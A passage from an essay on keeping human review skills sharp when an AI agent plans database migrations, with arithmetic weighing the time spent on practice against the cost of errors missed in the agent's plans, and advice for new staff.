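But those colonoscopies were routine work, and a doctor who overlooks an adenoma usually doesn't find out at the time. Practice may work better with feedback. The programmers without AI had to fix their own errors, and the support workers could see how customers responded. The engineer could get feedback by planning one migration in ten herself and then comparing her plan with the agent's. Where the plans differed, she would have to find out whether one was missing something or there was another reason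 for the difference.

Suppose this takes an extra hour for each of 50 migrations a year, or 50 hours in total. In the earlier example, with 500 migrations, an error rate of 2.5% and 20 hours of repair for each missed error, repairing the agent's mistakes would take 250 hours a year if she caught none of them. The practice would save at least as much time as it takes if it kept her catch rate at least 20 percentage points higher than it would be without practice. None of the studies above measured how much practice changes the catch rate, so a company would have to measure this itself by planting errors.

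A new colleague who has never planned a migration has no skill to maintain yet, so doing one in ten without the agent may not be enough for him. The programming trial suggests that on the other nine, he should ask the agent why each step is needed before he approves it.
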